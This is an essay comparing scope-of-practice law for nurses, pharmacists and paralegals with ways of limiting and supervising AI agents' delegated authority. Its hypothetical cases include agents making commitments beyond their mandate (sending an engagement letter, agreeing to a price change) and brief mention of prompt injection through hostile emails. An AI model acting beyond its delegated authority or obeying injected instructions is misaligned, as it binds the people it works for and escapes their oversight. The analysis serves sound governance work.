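# Scope-of-practice law as a model for delegating limited authority to AI agents

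## What scope-of-practice law is and why it is compared with AI delegation

Scope of practice is the set of activities that the law allows a member of an occupation to perform. For example, a physician may prescribe a sedative, while a registered nurse may give the drug but not choose it. In the United States, each state sets these limits in statutes called practice acts. A practice act defines an occupation's work and reserves it for people with a licence, which is the state's permission to do what it otherwise forbids. The act also sets up a licensing board, a public body that admits people to the occupation and supervises and disciplines them. Anyone who does the reserved work without a licence commits unauthorised practice.

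The Texas Nursing Practice Act follows this pattern. According to the medical reference publisher StatPearls, it establishes the Texas Board of Nursing, sets the criteria for a licence, defines the scope of two grades of nurse and sets out disciplinary measures. The Board adds binding rules and non-binding guidance for nurses. The guidance includes its *Position Statements*, last reviewed in January 2026, which explain how the Board interprets the act on matters from epidurals to artificial intelligence.

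Organisations that use AI now face a problem much like the one these statutes address. Software can do part of a skilled person's work, and somebody has to decide which part, who supervises it, and what happens when the software goes beyond it. American states have long answered these questions for human practitioners. The Supreme Court upheld their power to license physicians in 1889, in *Dent v. West Virginia*.

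### Nurses, pharmacists and paralegals

Nursing has several levels, each with its own licence. Practical nurses, called licensed vocational nurses in Texas, train for about a year. They have what the Texas Board of Nursing calls a directed scope, which means they work under supervision and care for patients with predictable needs. A registered nurse takes on complex patients and may practise nursing without supervision by another provider. The Board's *Registered Nurse Scope of Practice* sets out the statutory definition, which includes giving medication that a physician has ordered and excludes medical diagnosis and prescribing. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with a graduate degree, a national certificate and a further licence. In Texas they do medical work, including prescribing, under delegation from a physician, but many other states require no such arrangement. Experience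 alone does not move a nurse up a level, so a vocational nurse with ten years in home care still may not carry out the comprehensive assessment of a newly admitted patient.

Pharmacists dispense drugs, check prescriptions for wrong doses and dangerous combinations, and advise patients. Their technicians count, label and prepare medicines under supervision, but leave the clinical checks to the pharmacist. An agreement with a physician can widen a pharmacist's scope. In Texas, for example, pharmacists may write orders for managing a patient's drug therapy under a physician's written protocol, and nurses may carry out those orders.

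Most paralegals hold no licence. Green and Murphy explain in *Replacing This Old House* that the law reserves legal practice to lawyers, and that in most states the supreme court decides who may practise. A paralegal does legal work because a lawyer assigns it and is responsible for it. For example, according to the American Bar Association's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants* (2023), a trained and supervised assistant may take a prospective client's details, run a first check for conflicts of interest and collect a signature on the fee agreement, provided the client always has the chance to speak to the lawyer. Some state courts have begun to certify people other than lawyers for particular legal services. Green and Murphy find that the courts strictly limit nearly all of these new providers, whereas a lawyer's general licence covers any legal work the lawyer can do competently.

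Nurses and paralegals therefore get their authority from different places. The Texas Board says, "A nurse never works under the license of another provider." Nurses hold their own authority and owe their own duty to the patient, while a paralegal's authority comes from a lawyer. The distinction matters for AI because an agent without a licence is in something like the paralegal's position, but several proposals for medical AI would put it in the nurse's.

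### AI agents and their permissions

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that books a holiday. It can search for flights without permission, but it needs permission to read the user's calendar or buy the ticket. A permission here is a technical grant that lets the agent use a given tool, account or data source. They recommend that the user authorise purchases on named booking services that store the card and enforce a spending limit, rather than paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget.

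Usually one organisation, the developer, builds an agent's AI system and another, the deployer, puts it to work. A law firm that places an agent on its website to greet prospective clients is a deployer. The agent may pass parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), an ethics opinion for lawyers, describes a hypothetical firm that gives an agent the goal of engaging a new client. The agent creates one sub-agent to gather information, another to draft an engagement letter and a third to update the firm's records. To further that goal, one of them may send the letter without consulting the lawyer, and the recipient could reasonably conclude that the firm has taken the case.

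The software in that story never exceeds its permissions. The firm had allowed it to send messages, but nobody had given it authority to take on clients. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, makes the same distinction between recommending a firewall change and deploying it, which require different levels of authority. Permissions tend to miss such differences for a practical reason. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which proposes a way to control delegation among agents, notes that constraining everything an agent might do is difficult, whereas constraining the resources it can reach is more tractable. Legislators, by contrast, wrote nursing practice acts in terms of what a nurse does for a patient and left hospitals to control access to the drug cupboard.

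### Four limits on a single act

Scope is easily confused with competence, an employer's job limits, and technical capability. Competence is what a particular person can currently do safely. An employer's job limits may be narrower than scope or competence. A hospital can forbid its nurses to do something the state allows, but it cannot authorize them to go beyond the state's limits. Technical capability is what a person or machine is able to do, and it confers no authority. For example, a vocational nurse might well learn to thread a long catheter through a vein in the arm to the large vessels near the heart, but the Texas Board puts that procedure outside the vocational nurse's scope, and no course short of a registered nurse's education changes that.

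A nurse may perform an act only if it falls within the legal scope of practice, the nurse's own competence, the privileges granted by the institution, and the task as delegated. *Scope of Nursing Practice Decision-Making Framework* (Ballard, Haagenson and colleagues, 2016) turns most of these limits into a sequence of eight yes-or-no questions for American nurses. The first is whether any law or professional standard prohibits the act. The rest cover the published evidence, the workplace's policies, the nurse's education, documented proof of current competence, the available resources, what a reasonable and prudent nurse would do, and the nurse's readiness to accept accountability for the outcome. A wrong answer to any question ends the inquiry. North Dakota adopted the sequence in November 2016 and reaffirmed it in October 2022 (North Dakota Board of Nursing, *Scope of Nursing Practice Decision-Making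 Framework*, 2022).

Physician assistants, who practise medicine alongside physicians, have similar boundaries. *PA Scope of Practice*, published by their professional body, the AAPA, lists education and experience, state law, the policies of employers and facilities, and the needs of the patient. Neither list treats the delegated task as a separate limit, but a nurse still needs an order to give a drug, and that order sets its own limits.

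Suppose a physician in a Texas clinic asks a registered nurse to sedate a patient for a colonoscopy. The physician orders midazolam, a common sedative whose effects another drug can reverse. The aim is moderate sedation, in which the patient is drowsy but breathes unaided and responds to speech.

A nurse's authority to give moderate sedation depends first on legal scope. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Position Statements* put such sedation outside the vocational nurse's scope and say that it may fall within the registered nurse's. The Board uses "may" because the practice act and its own rules do not list tasks. Whether a particular nurse may go ahead also depends on competence, which includes training in sedation, familiarity with the reversal drug, and the ability to rescue a patient who becomes more deeply sedated than intended. The Board treats competence as part of scope, warning that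 what is within scope for one registered nurse is not necessarily so for another. The clinic should also have a written policy on assessing the patient beforehand, monitoring, emergency equipment and proof of the nurse's training. Finally, the order covers a specific drug and dose for a specific patient, so the nurse may not double the dose because the patient is restless.

Now suppose the physician asks for propofol instead. The nurse and the room are the same, and the injection is no harder to give. But propofol is an anaesthetic, small differences in dose can have very different effects, and no drug reverses it. The Board holds that giving it to such a patient is outside a registered nurse's scope except in a few situations, such as when an anaesthetist is physically present, or when the practitioner has current skill in emergency intubation and can safely break off the procedure to use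 it. Outside those situations, the nurse's duty to the patient overrides the physician's order. One exception lets a trained nurse use a computer-assisted sedation system as equipment in the nurse's own practice, provided that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal regulator of drugs and devices, has approved the system and the approval's safety conditions are met.

For most AI agents, these limits have only partial counterparts. The deployer's policies and permissions correspond to the institution's privileges, and the user's instruction corresponds to the order. Developers and deployers can test competence, but Ballard and colleagues require a nurse to have documented proof of competence in the specific task, and a good score on a general test is weaker evidence than that. The legal scope is mostly missing because there is no general practice act for software. A technical permission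 often substitutes for all four limits, so a firm's agent can send a letter that a paralegal would not have sent without being asked.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Physicians and health-policy scholars have developed the comparison most fully. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, start from a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe without a human's approval. They argue that the FDA's rules for medical software suit narrow tools but fit generative AI poorly, because it can take on many kinds of work. They propose licensing such systems roughly as states license physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* reproduces their table of parallels, which separates legal scope from institutional privileges, much as nursing does. A licence would set the system's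 approved functions, the patients it may serve and its degree of autonomy, and each hospital's AI committee would then decide how much of that scope to allow on site. In an editorial in the same journal, Rittenberg (2025) and two co-authors accepted that a model's mistakes can resemble a clinician's lapses of knowledge or judgement, but thought the proposal left critical details unresolved.

Others have more independent agents in mind. Hodges's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) describes agents that make care decisions with no clinician reviewing each case. Draft legislation borrows even more from the professions. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, covers any system that performs work on a specific patient that would count as licensed practice if a licensed provider did it. The *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) from the Cicero Institute,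 a conservative think tank, would treat advanced clinical AI as a "Provider" rather than a "Device". Utah already runs pilots in which AI systems prescribe within set limits, but state slides still list scope of practice, supervision and liability for medical AI as unsettled.

Some of the enthusiasm and some of the opposition come from parties with an interest in the outcome. *The Rise of the Nurse Practitioner*, which draws lessons for clinical AI from that occupation's history, comes from Oak HC/FT, an investment firm. AFT's *Healthcare workers warn* reports the objections of nurses and physicians whose own work is at stake. Their argument still deserves an answer. They fear that a licensing route would hand clinicians' responsibilities to machines and weaken the protection patients now have.

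Lawyers have compared AI agents to supervised assistants. The Oregon opinion applies the rule on supervising nonlawyers to chatbots and agents, and advises lawyers to approve an agent's autonomous actions. National Law Review compares an AI agent to a first-year associate and says the lawyer who deployed it is accountable. The comparison is inexact, though. Washington State Bar News' *Good Help* (2024) points out that the American Bar Association adopted its supervision rule in 1983 and that the rule refers to human nonlawyers. According to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026), the Oregon opinion has the lawyer supervise the company that provides the service and does not treat the agent itself as an assistant.

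That reading is close to a rival view, which keeps the professional duties but does not treat the machine as a professional. An opinion piece summarised in CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"* proposes leaving the algorithm unlicensed and making the organisations that develop and deploy it responsible for testing, disclosure, human oversight and record-keeping.

For agents that write code, manage accounts or book travel, delegation resembles scope-of-practice law mainly in vocabulary. Computer scientists use the terms "delegation", "scope" and "authority" to refer to credentials and access rules. It is less clear whether the legal mechanisms would work for these agents than for medical ones, because a licensed occupation already defines the work that medical agents do.

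### The argument and its five premises

The case for using scope-of-practice law as a model comes down to a claim that people can give AI agents limited authority safely by the means they already use for nurses, pharmacists and paralegals. It depends on five premises:

1. People can state the permitted part of the work in advance.
2. Whoever holds the authority can hand that part down without losing responsibility for it.
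3. Someone can watch the delegate closely enough.
4. Examiners can test whether the delegate is fit for the work.
5. Someone can find breaches and correct them.

All five premises hold only imperfectly for people. The Texas Board says "may" where a clear boundary would require "yes" or "no", and relies on a trained nurse's judgment to decide. Software engineers can make a boundary much harder to cross. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys systems that use cryptography to stop each further delegation from widening the permissions an agent received. But it notes that choosing the permissions in the first place may depend on an AI model. If the permissions are badly chosen, enforcing them strictly does not make the first premise hold.

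Under nursing's settled rule, the delegator transfers the authority to complete a task but "always maintains accountability" for its completion, according to *Five Rights of Nursing Delegation*. When the delegate is another licensed nurse, that nurse is also accountable. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Workplace and Employment* guidance holds every nurse responsible for the assignments they accept, and does not hold the assigning nurse responsible for every aspect of the care. When the delegate is an AI agent, there is no second person to hold accountable, so more of the responsibility falls on the deployer, the developer and whoever gave the instruction.

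Lawyers already see problems with supervising AI agents. National Law Review notes that an agent can take a dozen consequential actions between two status calls. A supervisor who approves each action loses much of the time the agent was meant to save, while one who checks weekly may not see letters until the agent has sent them.

The premises also depend on one another. Green and Murphy note that supervision and regulation after certification may justify different training and testing beforehand. Paralegals take no licensing examination, but a lawyer is responsible for everything they do, while nurse practitioners in the more permissive states have long training and little oversight. An AI agent that is hard to test might therefore still be usable under close supervision, and one that people cannot supervise closely would need much better evidence of fitness. Neither testing nor supervision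 can replace the first premise, because a regulator cannot identify breaches if nobody has stated what the agent may do.

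## Drawing the boundary: task lists, reserved acts and professional judgement

Legislators have three main ways to state what a practitioner may do. They can list the permitted tasks. They can list dangerous acts, reserve each one for named professions and leave other work open to anyone. Or they can set a general standard and leave it to practitioners to judge each act against it, who risk discipline if they judge badly. Engineers who limit AI agents use versions of all three.

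### Three ways to write a scope

Idaho's pharmacy rules used to grow one task at a time. In slides hosted by Idaho State University, Adams counts 725 words of rules on vaccines, 896 on epinephrine and 1,184 on delegating work to technicians. Other rules covered each type of facility, with 1,975 words on telepharmacy alone. A task list is easy to check, since a pharmacist or an inspector can look up the task. But a pharmacist who has learned to provide a new service must wait for a rule that covers it, even if the service is safe.

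California recently dropped task lists for some of the same work. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1503* (2025) repealed seven sections of the state's pharmacy law. Pharmacists may now supply contraception, nicotine replacement, and HIV and travel medicines under an accepted standard of care, according to a law firm's summary, Quarles' *California Enacts Sweeping Pharmacy Bill Extending Board Sunset*. The change covers only certain services, as the California State Board of Pharmacy's *Board of Pharmacy Policy Statement* (2025) explains. Lists still suit legislators who want tight control, and Utah's AI prescribing pilots use a list of permitted drugs.

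Ontario's *Regulated Health Professions Act, 1991* restricts 14 "controlled acts", including giving an injection, setting a broken bone, delivering a baby and prescribing a drug. Nobody providing health care may perform one unless a statute for their profession authorises it or an authorised practitioner has delegated it to them. The College of Respiratory Therapists of Ontario's *Controlled Acts, Public Domain & Authorized Acts* describes these acts as posing a significant risk of harm. Taking a pulse is not on the list, so anyone may do it. The Act makes exceptions for emergencies, supervised students and family life, so a parent may inject a child with insulin at home.

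A list of 14 acts cannot anticipate every danger, so Ontario also bans anyone from treating or advising people about their health where serious bodily harm is reasonably foreseeable, except professionals working within their own scope. The province amended its separate regulation on controlled acts (Ontario, 1996), which sets exemptions and conditions, 15 times between 2020 and 2025. *Design, delivery and effectiveness of health practitioner regulation systems*, a review of research on professional regulation, raises a different concern, that blanket restrictions by occupation may hamper team-based care.

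Idaho now uses a general standard. Under the Idaho Legislature's *Practice of Pharmacy* (2024), pharmacists must decide for themselves whether an act is within their practice. They work through three questions:

1. Does any state or federal law expressly prohibit the act?
2. Is the act consistent with the person's education, training and experience?
3. Would a reasonable and prudent person with similar education, training and experience provide the same care in a similar setting?

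Pharmacists apply the same test when they decide whether to delegate an act to someone they supervise. The test began as a pharmacy board rule, and the legislature moved it into statute in 2024.

No rule lists the blood tests an Idaho pharmacist must check before prescribing a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. But *Pharmacist Prescriptive Authority* explains that the board can discipline a pharmacist who skips tests that other qualified pharmacists would have checked. This standard can also change without new legislation. Lynch and Williams quote an Idaho court's remark that standards of care are sensitive to changes in how health services are delivered.

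This flexibility creates uncertainty about what pharmacists may do. With a task list, they could look up whether an act was legal. *BOP Board Chairman Guidance on Navigating Permissibility* (Jonas, 2023) instead tells them to ask whether they could justify a decision as lawful and good care, and whether another prudent pharmacist would make it. It advises anyone unsure whether an act is legal to consult an attorney.

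### Two lines that are hard to draw

Nursing boards commonly let practical nurses carry out focused assessments but reserve comprehensive assessments for registered nurses. The Oklahoma Board of Nursing uses a national definition of a focused assessment as an appraisal of the patient's current situation. This appraisal contributes to the registered nurse's comprehensive assessment and helps the practical nurse decide whom to inform and when. The Massachusetts Board of Registration in Nursing lets practical nurses collect data and perform focused assessments, but not the systematic assessment that leads to a nursing diagnosis.

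These two assessments can look identical. After a patient's fall, either nurse might shine a light into the patient's eyes, test the strength of each hand and ask what day it is. A staff reply in the Maryland Board of Nursing's *FAQ* (2016) suggests that practical, registered and advanced practice nurses can all perform a neurological assessment, but that they differ in how far they may interpret the findings, which interventions they may choose and what care they may plan.

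It is hard to draw this line with a task list, because "neurological assessment" would appear on every nurse's list. Ontario avoids the problem by leaving assessment off its list of controlled acts. It reserves the act of telling a patient that a particular disease is causing their symptoms, when the patient will foreseeably rely on it. That act is easier to observe than a nurse's interpretation, but it comes later, when a poor assessment may already have done harm. A general standard can distinguish the two assessments, since a prudent practical nurse would pass worrying findings to a registered nurse, but it depends on nurses recognising the limits of their training. The Maryland staff would not say how the line applied to the form they had been asked about, because they feared people would treat an informal opinion as law.

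The line between legal information and legal advice is similarly hard to draw. The National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* (2025) defines information as general statements about laws and procedures. Advice applies the law to someone's particular facts and recommends a course of action, and in most states only lawyers may give it. Yet the same sentence can fall on either side of the line. "A landlord must give notice in writing" is information on a courthouse poster, but it is close to advice when a chatbot gives it to a tenant who has just described being evicted by telephone.

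States define this boundary very differently. Georgia allows only licensed attorneys to provide "legal services or advice". California has no statutory definition of legal practice, and its courts have described it as whatever attorneys do in a representative capacity, which gives a software developer little guidance. Alaska's much narrower rule applies only to people who claim to be attorneys and either represent someone in court or are paid to give advice or prepare legal documents.

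Two states have written exceptions for software. North Carolina exempts websites that generate a legal document from a customer's answers, provided that a North Carolina lawyer has reviewed each blank template and every part that might appear in the finished document. This is in effect a task list, and it works because the software can only assemble text that a lawyer has already read. A language model that writes each answer from scratch has no template to review. Texas exempts software that carries a clear and conspicuous statement that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. Any developer can meet that condition, but the tenant may well rely on the answer anyway. Ontario's rule on diagnosis depends on whether the person is likely to rely on the diagnosis, and under that test a disclaimer alone would not necessarily be enough.

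The National Center for State Courts argues that the distinction between information and advice no longer makes sense now that people put detailed questions to chatbots. It offers states three options that they can combine: permit vetted AI tools, test services in a supervised programme, or narrow the offence of unauthorised practice of law so that it covers only people who hold themselves out as lawyers. The last would be by far the easiest to apply, since a regulator would only need to know what a service called itself. But it would also allow bad advice from a service that was open about being a machine. The paper reports that few AI legal tools have been rigorously studied.

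### How engineers write a scope for an agent

For AI agents, a task list corresponds to a list of allowed tools, accounts or websites. Reserved acts correspond to actions the agent may never take, or may take only with a human's approval. A professional standard corresponds to a limit stated by purpose, such as "use my email to arrange meetings".

South and colleagues separate the resources an agent may use from the tasks it may perform. Resources are usually discrete, so ordinary software can enforce limits on them, such as making a folder read-only. People can describe an open-ended task in plain English, but phrases such as "sensitive data" or "private emails" mean different things in different contexts. They therefore recommend starting with strict limits on resources and adding written instructions as guidance.

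South and colleagues also describe a way to turn written instructions into formal rules. For example, a user writes that the agent may read and edit the directories for a project called "projectAlpha" but not its financial folders. A language model converts this into a policy that names the folders, including a ban on one called "financials2023". The user then checks, corrects and approves the policy, because the model might leave out a folder of invoices with a less obvious name. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss such errors too, particularly in long policies.

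The agent then needs a way to show its scope to the services it deals with. South and colleagues propose a delegation credential based on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, widely used protocols that let people sign in to one service with an account from another and share selected data between services. It works as follows:

1. The user signs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues an ID token with information about the user.
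2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent has its own ID token, which carries a unique identifier and can also describe the agent's capabilities and limitations.
3. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens. It sets out the scope of the agent's authority and gives an expiry time or a way to revoke it. It can also summarise the agent's goal and say where to send records of what the agent does.
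4. The agent presents its credentials to a service, such as a booking site, which verifies them through the provider.
5. The service compares each request with the scope and refuses anything outside it.

The scope for the agent that books a holiday would include the approved sites and the spending limit, and could include an end date. A booking site can enforce all of these without knowing why the agent is buying a ticket.

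The credential can also state what the agent is unable to do. South and colleagues imagine a physician's agent that signs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the available information. A credential that stated the limitation would have let the portal send the video to a human for review. In nursing terms, such a credential would include some information about the agent's competence as well as its scope.

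*Overlaying Governance* proposes adding conditions that software checks at each request. For example, an employee could let an agent read her mailbox only while the agent is running inside the company's network. These conditions make a permission more precise about time and place, which a computer can measure, but they do not help the computer decide whether an email is a negotiation.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, start earlier, with an organisation that has not yet decided what to build. Their "delegated-autonomy boundary" is the set of decisions about what people may delegate to an AI system, how much authority and oversight it should have, and how control returns to a human. The organisation first records why it needs an agent. In one example, a hospital that wants an agent to coordinate patients' discharge must state in advance what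 improvement would justify it: a reduction of at least 20% in delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes. In another, they reject an agent for reviewing code because a simpler use of a language model would do.

If using an agent is justified, the organisation writes a delegation policy with six parts: purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance, and how the policy will change. The authority part sorts actions into three tiers. The hospital's agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. It may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order. The purpose part defines when the work is finished and when the agent must stop, for example if chart data are still missing after two hours.

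This policy combines all three ways of writing a scope. Its ban on sending instructions to the patient resembles Ontario's rule on communicating a diagnosis, because both apply where a patient might act on what they are told. Arora and colleagues think developers can already turn some of the policy into software, including lists of permitted tools and triggers for human approval. They concede that expressing purpose needs a richer notation, which nobody has yet developed. They consulted two experienced practitioners on the design but have not tested it on a working system.

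### When the same tool call means different things

Suppose a small design firm gives an agent access to its owner's calendar and email to arrange meetings. The owner asks it to set up a meeting with a printing company, and the agent proposes Tuesday at three. The printer replies that Tuesday is fine and asks whether the firm will renew its contract at a five per cent higher price, so that the papers can be ready. The agent, trying to settle the meeting, answers, "Yes, that works. See you on Tuesday."

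The access-control software treats the two messages alike, because the agent used the same email tool and account to write to the same person. But the second message may have accepted a new price. Like the engagement letter in the Oregon opinion, that would be a commitment nobody authorised the agent to make. Even a careful reader could not be sure whether "that works" refers to the day or the price. The printer might reasonably take it to mean both, and South and colleagues point out that agency law can bind a firm to acts that a reasonable outsider believes it has authorised.

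Nurses in Maryland face the same difficulty, where one neurological examination falls within three different scopes of practice. The law still works because a nurse understands what the examination is for and can stop before making a decision reserved for someone else. An AI model may also recognise that the printer has changed the subject, but its deployer cannot rely on this, because models misread instructions and outsiders can hide instructions to the agent in an email (prompt injection).

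One remedy is for the firm to narrow the tool by replacing free-form email with a form that holds only a date, a time and a place. South and colleagues call this kind of restriction schema validation, and ordinary software can check it reliably. The agent could no longer agree to a price, because the form has no field for one, but it also could not pass on other useful details, such as where the printer should park.

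Alternatively, the owner could approve every message before the agent sends it. But South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who face too many approval requests grant them without reading. "Yes, that works" is the kind of message a tired person would approve. The firm might ask for approval only when a message concerns money, but it would need a way to recognise those messages, and a search for prices or currency signs would miss this one. A second AI model that read the whole exchange would be more likely to notice. But it would still be interpreting ordinary language, which South and colleagues consider too unreliable to enforce a policy alone, and a hostile email could mislead the second model too.

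The firm could also tell the printer what the agent is for by including the agent's goal in its delegation token. If the goal was to schedule a meeting, the printer's software could treat the agent's apparent agreement on price as unauthorised. When two agents work together under South and colleagues' scheme, each checks the other's credential before acting on a request, but a person reading email at the printing company would probably not check anything.

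All these remedies work better when the consequential act is a separate step. A hospital can withhold the tool that sends instructions to patients, and a firm can withhold access to the system that issues purchase orders. In those cases, the agent's permissions match the legal boundary quite closely. Negotiation, diagnosis and legal advice are harder to restrict this way because people do them in ordinary sentences. A legal chatbot may move from giving information to giving advice without calling a tool.

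### Which form suits a general-purpose model

A pharmacist's scope of practice roughly matches their training. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, discuss a diagnosis and write software, whatever job its deployer has given it. Its scope therefore has to exclude tasks it is able to do, which affects how well each way of writing a scope works.

A list of allowed tools prevents an agent from using any unlisted tool, however capable the model is. But some tools are nearly as general as the model. An agent with email or a web browser can attempt most kinds of office work, so even a short list can give it a very wide scope. A deployer can limit that scope by granting only narrow tools, but this removes much of the reason for using a general-purpose model.

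A list of reserved acts leaves an AI model more room to be useful than a list of permitted tasks. *HB4804*, which Representative Bob Morgan introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, shows what such a list might look like for AI in nursing. It lists ten things an AI system may not do, including making delegation decisions, changing a care plan and, unless a nurse reviews and approves the decision, admitting or discharging a patient. The list also includes focused assessments, which practical nurses may do, so an AI system would be allowed to do less than a practical nurse.

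The Illinois bill's list is harder to enforce than Ontario's because it includes "nursing judgment", which an inspector cannot observe as they could an injection. Most of Ontario's controlled acts are physical, so an AI agent that works only through software could not perform them. The main ones it could perform are communicating a diagnosis, prescribing and psychotherapy. Prescribing suits a reserved-acts rule well because a prescription is a distinct order that software can hold until a human approves it, whereas the other two take place in conversation. A reserved-acts rule also permits everything it does not list, which is risky when the delegate can do so much. Ontario's general ban on foreseeably dangerous treatment limits what people can do outside the list, but it requires someone to foresee the danger.

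A general standard would cover situations that neither kind of list addresses, but Idaho's test would be much weaker for an AI model than for a pharmacist. Its second question limits pharmacists to acts that their education, training and experience have prepared them for. A general-purpose model's training includes material on medicine, law, engineering and much else, so almost any act would be consistent with it. The third question requires a comparison with a prudent person of similar training, but no person has training similar to a model's.

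The comparison works if it is with a human in the same job. A prudent assistant hired to arrange meetings would have referred the printer's question to the owner. Deployers can use this standard wherever people already do similar work, and it gives an agent better guidance than a list of tools. But the standard may shift. If many firms let their agents agree to small price changes, that could become normal practice, and an agent that did it would look prudent. Pharmacists can also lose their licences if they judge badly.

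For most office agents, it is sensible to use all three and to rely on the standard as little as possible. The design firm could give its agent access to the calendar and email, keep it out of the purchasing system, and tell it to refer any question about price to the owner. The first two limits hold whatever the model does. The third works only if the model identifies a question as being about price.

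## Delegation: what may be handed down and who remains responsible

When an act falls within a nurse's scope, the nurse still has to decide whether to do it personally or delegate it. American nurses use a test called the five rights of delegation, set out in the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019) from the American Nurses Association (ANA), a professional body, and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN). The guidelines apply where a state's practice act doesn't address delegation, and they cover delegation to someone with a lower licence or to assistive personnel such as nursing aides.

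### The five rights

Suppose a hospital nurse wants an aide to check a diabetic patient's blood sugar with a finger-prick meter. The nurse needs all five of the following:

1. The right task. The test is in the aide's job description or the hospital's written policies, and the hospital has provided any training the aide needs.
2. The right circumstance. The patient is stable. If that changes, the aide must tell the nurse, who then reconsiders the delegation.
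3. The right person. The nurse, the hospital and the aide all have to make sure that the aide has the skill.
4. The right directions and communication. The nurse explains what to measure on this patient, how to do it and when to report back. The aide asks about anything unclear, agrees to do the test, and may not change anything without consulting the nurse.
5. The right supervision and evaluation. The nurse monitors the work, stays available to step in, follows up afterwards and evaluates the result.

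A technical permission, such as an agent's access to the hospital's messaging system, covers little more than the right task. The other four rights depend on the patient, the delegate and conditions at the time. A patient may be stable when the nurse delegates a task and unstable an hour later, but the permission stays the same.

Nurses can delegate activities but not nursing judgement. An aide may take a blood sugar reading and report that it is low, but the nurse decides whether to give the patient sugar, withhold insulin or call a physician. The American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) also rule out delegating any activity that requires clinical reasoning or critical decision making. Taken literally, that would leave almost nothing to delegate, because even an aide has to notice that a patient looks pale and decide whether to mention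 it. In practice, the aide reports what seems wrong and leaves the response to the nurse.

Activity and judgement are harder to separate when the delegate is an AI agent. A nurse who doubts a blood sugar reading can repeat the test. But an agent that summarises a patient's chart has to choose what to leave out, and a nurse who reads only the summary cannot see what is missing. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) forbids lawyers to delegate professional judgement to AI, and notes that an agent can influence a lawyer's strategy by deciding which issues to put first, even if it never formally makes a decision. The guidance therefore tells lawyers to review and approve all outputs, decisions, advice and filings.

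Delegation differs from assignment, although nurses have argued for years about where the difference lies. In the guidelines, a nurse assigns work that is a routine part of someone's job and that their basic training covered. A nurse delegates a specific task beyond that role, so the delegate needs extra training and proof of competence. For example, taking blood pressure is an assignment if aides learn it in their basic course, while the finger-prick test is a delegation if the hospital taught it to them later. The guidelines do not cover handoffs, in which one nurse transfers responsibility for a patient to another with the same kind of licence.

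A general-purpose AI model has no basic course, so none of its work is routine in this sense. A deployer that followed the nursing rule would treat each new kind of work as a delegation and look for evidence that the agent can do it. Someone who gives an agent an inbox and stops reading the messages is attempting something closer to a handoff, but nobody has taken over the responsibility.

### Who answers for a mistake

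*Five Rights of Nursing Delegation* states that the delegator always remains accountable, but this does not make the nurse responsible for every mistake. ANA and NCSBN hold the nurse accountable for the patient's overall care and the delegate fully responsible for the delegated activity. Before nurses delegate, the employer appoints a nurse leader to decide which tasks staff may delegate, to whom and in what circumstances. The employer also writes the policies, gives delegates access to training, tests their competence and keeps the results on file.

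Suppose the blood sugar check goes wrong. If the patient was already unstable, the nurse should not have delegated the check. If the hospital never tested the aide on the meter, the hospital is at fault. The aide is also at fault if they accepted the task without feeling competent, and so is the nurse if they did not ask about the aide's competence. If a trained aide misreads the meter, the aide is responsible for the error, and the nurse for any failure to give clear instructions or follow up.

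Paralegals usually have no licence to lose, so professional discipline falls on the lawyer. The American Bar Association's *Rule 5.3* is a model for state rules such as the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 5.3* (2015). The Massachusetts rule requires a firm's managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to put measures in place that keep assistants' conduct compatible with lawyers' duties. A lawyer who directly supervises an assistant must make reasonable efforts to ensure that this assistant's conduct is compatible too. Lawyers are also responsible for an assistant's misconduct if they order it or knowingly ratify it. A manager or supervisor is also responsible if they learn of the misconduct while there is still time to prevent or reduce the harm and fail to take reasonable action.

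The rule does not make a lawyer responsible for everything a paralegal does, though it is often summarized that way. If a well-supervised paralegal secretly forges a signature and the lawyer finds out too late to do anything, the forgery is not the lawyer's own violation of the rule. Whether the client can sue the firm is a separate matter.

The part of the rule about knowledge is much less useful for AI agents, because they may act faster than a lawyer can follow. The lawyer's responsibility therefore depends mostly on what the lawyer did before the agent started. Under the Massachusetts comment, supervision should take into account that assistants lack legal training and are not subject to professional discipline. An AI model may be able to answer many legal questions, but it is not subject to professional discipline either.

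The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use Best Practices Under Existing Professional Conduct Rules* says that AI creates no new ethical duties for lawyers, but bars still have to decide which existing duty covers an agent. NWSidebar reads the Oregon opinion to mean that the lawyer supervises the company that supplies the agent. On that reading, the Massachusetts comment on outside providers is a natural guide. It tells lawyers to consider a provider's experience and reputation, the nature of the service and the terms protecting client information. The State Bar of California instead derives a duty to supervise the software itself from the lawyer's duty of competence, so a California lawyer could not meet that duty just by choosing a reputable vendor.

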